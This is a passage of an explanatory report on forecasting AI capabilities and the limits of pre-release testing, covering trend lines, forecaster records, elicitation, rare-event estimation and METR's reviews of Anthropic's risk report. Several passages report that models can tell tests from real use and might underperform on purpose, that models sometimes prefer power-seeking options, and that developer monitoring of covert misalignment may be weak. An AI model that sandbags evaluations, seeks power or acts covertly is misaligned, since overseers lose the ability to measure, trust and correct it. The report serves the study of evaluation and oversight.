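All these methods assume that the new model resembles the old ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested what happens when the new model is much stronger, comparing methods that estimate a model's full benchmark score from a tenth of the questions, using other models' answers as a guide. When the methods learned from weaker models and had to predict the scores of the top 30%, all but one did worse than averaging a model's scores on a random sample of questions, because the patterns they had learned no longer applied.

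A new kind of task has no earlier scores to show how difficult it is. If no model had ever taken test C in the invented table, nobody could have predicted the new model's score on it. Demand ratings like Zhou and colleagues' could help, but only if the rubrics cover the abilities the task needs.

A new training method can change the relationship between scores. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the extra computing that reasoning models do before they answer. Reasoning models also changed the slopes of the two best-known trend lines.

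### Extending a trend line

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), METR predicted from this trend that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

So far, the seven-month doubling trend has underestimated new models. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Doubling every seven months would have given a horizon of about 4 hours by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out with one of about 12 hours. METR had noted in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes the update that confirmed the speedup, with horizons growing roughly tenfold a year instead of the 3.3 times implied by the earlier trend. Even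 tenfold growth from GPT-5 would have given only about 7 hours by February, though one model can easily be above or below a trend.

Forecasts that allowed for some acceleration were also too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes one made early in 2026. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The author raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, but decided a month later that it was still too low. By November, METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week, though it used a new set of tasks, so the comparison is inexact.

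The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, had a similar change of slope. Epoch AI calculates that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training, and by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024. Extending the slower line to June 2026 gives about 144, but Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5. Extending the faster line gives 169.9 for the next record if it comes at the end of 2026, with a 90% interval from 166.2 to 176.3. The interval allows for scatter around the line but not for another change of slope.

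Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking it on later data. For the index, the time horizon and a set of maths benchmarks, two straight lines did best, one for each type of model. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, but their forecasts for 2028 would be quite different. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, a single line did best, with no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that the speed-up may be limited to maths and programming, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The index and the time horizon also rely on similar tests, so the same measurement error could have distorted both trends, as Lewis points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*.

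A forecaster in early 2024 could not have fitted the second trend line, because no reasoning models existed yet. Trend lines work well between changes in method, but so far nobody has found a way to use them to predict when the next change will come.

### The record of human forecasters

People can take news and rumours into account, but they have also missed sudden changes. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The record was then about 7%. The forecasters expected it to reach about 13% by mid-2022 and 52% by 2025, but it reached 50% in June 2022.

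The forecasts for 2025 were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people. On three of its benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues had published trend forecasts for almost the same date:

| Benchmark | Best score when forecasting began | Trend forecast | Median human forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
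| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

(On RE-Bench, 1 is the level of human experts. The starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while the survey was open.)

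Human forecasts and trend forecasts had similar errors on the first two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, the human forecasts were far more accurate, but the trend forecast was for a simple setup with no special tools, so it was bound to be lower than the best result. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for a simple setup were 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between the 54% forecast and the higher forecast of 87% is much larger than the error in the higher one, so a forecaster has to specify how much effort will go into getting good results from the model.

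The respondents were unrepresentative of experts as a whole. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this sooner were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

They were worse at predicting effects outside benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give real help to someone with only basic training. One event can't prove a 30% forecast wrong, but regulators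 most need answers to questions like this one.

### Averages and particular feats

None of these trends or surveys pointed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis or the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in autumn 2026. The index and the time horizon were both rising quickly, so there was reason to expect stronger results in mathematics. But even a perfect forecast of the FrontierMath score would not have shown which open problems AI would solve or when.

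An average score is easier to predict than a single feat because it combines many questions, and surprises on individual questions partly cancel out. A feat depends on one problem, and as long as every model fails at it, nobody can tell how close models are to solving it.

Suppose there are 200 famous open problems and AI has a 1% chance of solving each one this year, independently of the others. The chance that it solves at least one is 87%, so a forecaster could confidently predict a breakthrough while giving any particular problem almost no chance. But if the chance per problem is 0.1%, the chance of a breakthrough is only 18%. Forecasters can't easily tell 1% from 0.1% using a record that contains no successes.

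Forecasters can still put probabilities on named feats and check them afterwards. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) does this for five areas, including maths and video games. In each area, it names an easier task that it gives AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one that it gives about a 20% chance. If these probabilities are right, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Ten forecasts are too few to judge by, since AI would do all five easier tasks about a third of the time even if the forecaster were perfectly calibrated. Finding out whether anyone can predict feats reliably would take hundreds of such forecasts, and the rarest and most dangerous feats would contribute very little evidence.

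## What testing before release can establish

Once a model exists, its developer can give it tasks instead of extrapolating from earlier models. One success can be enough to show that it can do something. If a model breaks into a test network once, without help and without having seen the solution, it can break into networks of that kind, though perhaps not reliably. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the same model may succeed with better instructions.

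To get from "the model failed our tests for X" to "the model cannot do X", a developer needs four further premises:

1. The tests cover the ways in which the model could do X.
2. The testers' elicitation (their prompts, tools and computing budget) was good enough.
3. The model was trying.
4. Tools that people add later will not change the answer.

The difficulty of proving that a model cannot do something already affects releases. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review prepared with help from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025. Tests had neither shown nor ruled out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons.

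The claim that a model cannot do X is easier to believe when the model fails by a wide margin. If it fails at a much easier version of X, even with a lot of help, then small flaws in the four premises hardly matter. That margin shrinks as models improve.

### Whether the tests cover the danger

A model could help someone make a dangerous chemical by answering questions, by working out from a photograph why an experiment failed, or by writing code to run laboratory equipment. A set of written questions tests only the first of these.

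A model's score can depend even on the format of the questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test. Testers have to use both formats because they can't apply a standard correction to the results from one. They can't infer the size of the gap from those results, and its direction differs between safety and capability tests.

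Tests also stop measuring the limits of a model's abilities once the model saturates them. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The model had saturated the company's tests of autonomy, so the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. A survey does provide some evidence, because people who use a model every day see it do far more than any benchmark contains. But 16 people is a small sample, and employees have a stake in the answer.

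### Whether the testers got the best out of the model

Testers usually run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, instructions and a way to keep notes. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that published scores therefore reflect both the model's abilities and what the scaffold allows. The effect can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's 2024 finding that, on certain agentic tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

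The most systematic recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual to work with, let them submit answers repeatedly, and summarised their earlier work when it grew too long for them to read at once. These are the average gains from raising the token budget:

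| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

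On HealthBench, the token budget grew about 600-fold and the score barely moved, which is good evidence that more tokens don't help with this setup. The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro is weaker evidence, because the budget there less than doubled. The FrontierMath figure is rough, since the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

The hacking results matter most for safety. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. Newer models also tended to make better use of large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. Testing with a token budget that was large enough for last year's model may therefore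 underestimate this year's.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the model's score by 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. Whether a safety test should include such feedback depends on the danger being tested. A hacker finds out immediately whether an attack has worked, but someone trying to make a pathogen may wait weeks for an ambiguous result.

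McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so their results are lower bounds. Testers can't prove that a model will never be able to do a task, because someone may find a better method. But they can plot success against the amount of computing used and see whether the curve is still rising. If it stays flat near zero over a hundredfold increase, they can reasonably conclude that the model can't do the task with those tools and that much computing.

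The third premise, that the model was trying, has also become harder to defend. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it.

### What changes after release

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) imagines two hospitals that use the same model. In the first, a doctor asks about a drug interaction and gets the model's immediate answer. In the second, the software makes the model ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies before it recommends anything. The general form of the argument is

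B = f(M, S, C)

Testing a model alone can't establish how it will behave if its scaffold and setting can vary. The setting includes who the users are and who supervises them.

This is a thought experiment, but its point also applies to capabilities. As the section on human level described, changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6's scores on ARC-AGI-3 without any change to the model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can retest it when new tools appear and withdraw it if necessary. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies, so it has to judge before release what the model could do with tools that don't exist yet.

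Bengio and colleagues report that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, a problem they call the "evaluation gap". They also note that leading systems perform unevenly across tasks, so it is risky to infer success or failure on one task from another.

Making the test resemble real use can narrow the gap. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a method that samples a new model's responses in realistic contexts to forecast how often it will misbehave after release. The forecasts gave a stronger signal than traditional tests did. When the researchers applied the method to past models, it also helped identify kinds of failure that nobody was tracking at the time, which helps address the weakness in the first premise. Tool use is the hardest to simulate, because if a model once edited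 a file or a database, the simulation has to recreate it as it was at that moment.

### Rare events and a billion users

Suppose that a model fails all 60 attempts at a dangerous task. If its true chance of success is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is

(1 − p)^60

This equals 5% when p is about 4.9%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 5%. (A quick approximation for n failures in a row is 3/n.)

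Suppose the model has a billion users and one in a million of them tries the task. At a 5% success rate, about 50 of those 1,000 people succeed on their first attempt, and anyone who tries 60 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million failures in a row. These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that users' prompts resemble the testers' prompts.

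Simulating deployment doesn't remove this problem. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's method can't precisely estimate how often events occur once they become rare enough. Any method that only counts events has this limit.

Importance sampling gets around this by making the rare event common and then correcting for having done so. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version. Suppose that the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and that each of those answers is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original model. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful, and each counts as a thousandth of one. The estimated rate for the original is

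50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. Someone who took 500 answers from the original would have only a 5% chance of seeing even one harmful answer. The method really does estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but for one prompt at a time. It could also miss a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives.

The danger may instead lie in an unusual prompt that no tester happened to write. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast how bad the worst prompt will be in a large deployment. They measure the chance that each test prompt produces the harmful answer, even when that chance is tiny. They then take the ten most dangerous prompts, fit a line to them and extend it. In its simplest form, the line is

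−ln Q(n) = c × n^−k

Q(n) is the chance of a harmful answer to a prompt so dangerous that only one prompt in n is as bad or worse, and c and k are fitted numbers. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Suppose that −ln Q halves with every tenfold increase in n:

| Number of prompts (n) | Chance of harm from the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% |
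| 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 37% |

A tester who tried 1,000 prompts once each would most likely see nothing harmful. But the tester could use each prompt's small probability of producing a harmful response to predict that, among 100,000 prompts, one would probably produce a harmful response about a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models, using prompts that asked about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the truth, and 72% were that close over a wider range of test sizes. The average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of 10. Many of those misses involved probabilities so small that the absolute error was also small. The method underestimated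 the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve. Underestimates are worse than overestimates here because they give developers false confidence.

The researchers also forecast whether a model would choose bad options, such as seeking power, when companies gave it different instructions about its role. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. A developer needs a forecast when no instruction in the test set has made the model prefer the bad option, and on those questions the forecasts were off by an average of 14 points.

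The method has important limits. For most of the misuse forecasts, the researchers measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any useful answer takes much more computation. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, but forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones means extrapolating a millionfold. They also assumed that prompts after release would be of the same kind as the test prompts. But attackers adapt and share what works, so a prompt that one person in a million would think of is no longer rare once someone posts it online.

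Developers might also make a model's worst behaviour easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) repeatedly splits a set of training tasks into a small group and a large one, and uses the small group to forecast the worst risk in the large one. It then trains the model to reduce the forecast's errors. A model could become predictable by becoming reliably dangerous, so the training applies a change only when it would also lower the risk on that task.

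### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of a developer using tests like these to judge risk. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would cause little expected harm, and that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely.

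The last claim combines four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to go wrong, the way these particular models were trained, and an assessment of their behaviour. Anthropic thinks that each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". How much stronger the combined evidence is depends on how far the four could fail for the same reason. Two checks that each miss a misaligned model 20% of the time will both miss it only 4% of the time if their failures are independent, but 20% of the time if they always miss the same models.

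In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

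These two judgements are compatible, just as an inspector may think a stone house is unlikely to burn down and still not trust its smoke alarm. But METR's reassurance depends on a claim about what the models cannot do, and such claims stop being true as models improve.

METR's access was limited, too. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR received extensive non-public data for a second review, published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could not say for certain whether they had, even though the models were finished and it had the additional data.

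### Mathematical guarantees

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, is funding an attempt to replace such judgements with proofs. Its *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ) programme is based on the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system will be able to do, when and why. DARPA objects that testers currently give AI systems quizzes designed as if for people, even though just rewording a question may change a system's answer.

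IC News' *DARPA schedules AIQ Proposers Day* lists three levels of problem, which examples from arithmetic can illustrate:

- The specific problem level concerns individual inputs and outputs, such as whether a model will multiply 47 by 36 correctly.
- The level of classes of problems concerns collections of inputs, such as all multiplications of two-digit numbers.
- The natural class level concerns which inputs a system will handle well because of its design or training data, such as whether networks of a certain type can learn multiplication at all.

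A sample can already provide a kind of guarantee at the second level. If a model gets 300 randomly chosen multiplications right, its error rate is probably below 1%. But this holds only for multiplications drawn in the same way, not for the same multiplications written as word problems. A proof could cover both forms. The third level is closest to what Miotti wants, because a developer chooses the design and data before training, and a theorem about them would not require a scale of intelligence.

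One set of AIQ teams works on the theory and another tests it. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the company's $3.7 million contract to build testing software, which will compare the theories' predictions with the behaviour of current, full-scale models. The tests will include difficult problems from outside the usual range. Testing on full-scale models is sensible because a theorem about a simplified network may not apply to a real one. A guarantee can also be true but too loose to be useful, as when it only limits a model's error rate to at most 100%.

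Progress so far seems modest. Patrick Shafto, who manages the programme, gave a keynote about its first year at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The talk's abstract, in *Combining theory and benchmarks*, describes existing evaluation as offering "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". It mentions "promising avenues" towards guarantees but does not announce a guarantee for any full-scale model.

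### What the rules ask for

Rules mostly require developers to test their models and explain their reasoning, because nobody could prove that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a company will manage risks as its models become more capable. Most such measures were voluntary when they wrote, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them law.

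The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", as *Safety Under Scaffolding* notes. If changing the answer format can move a safety score by up to 20 points, a regulator applying that standard has to specify the test as well as the required score.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, calls for forecasts. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models may pose "systemic" risks define a series of risk tiers and estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies. They must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

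The Code leaves the choice of method to the developer. Suppose that a company ties its next tier to a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of human work, and that its best model is at 40 hours. Two more doublings would take about seven months at the recent pace of tenfold growth a year, or 14 months at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. To reflect this uncertainty, a forecast would have to give at least that range, and a wider one if the company wasn't sure that the danger began at 160 hours.

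The company would also need a way to tell when the forecast had come true. METR's November review suggests this may be the harder part, because a predicted date for crossing a threshold is hard to check if evaluators can't agree whether a finished model has crossed it.
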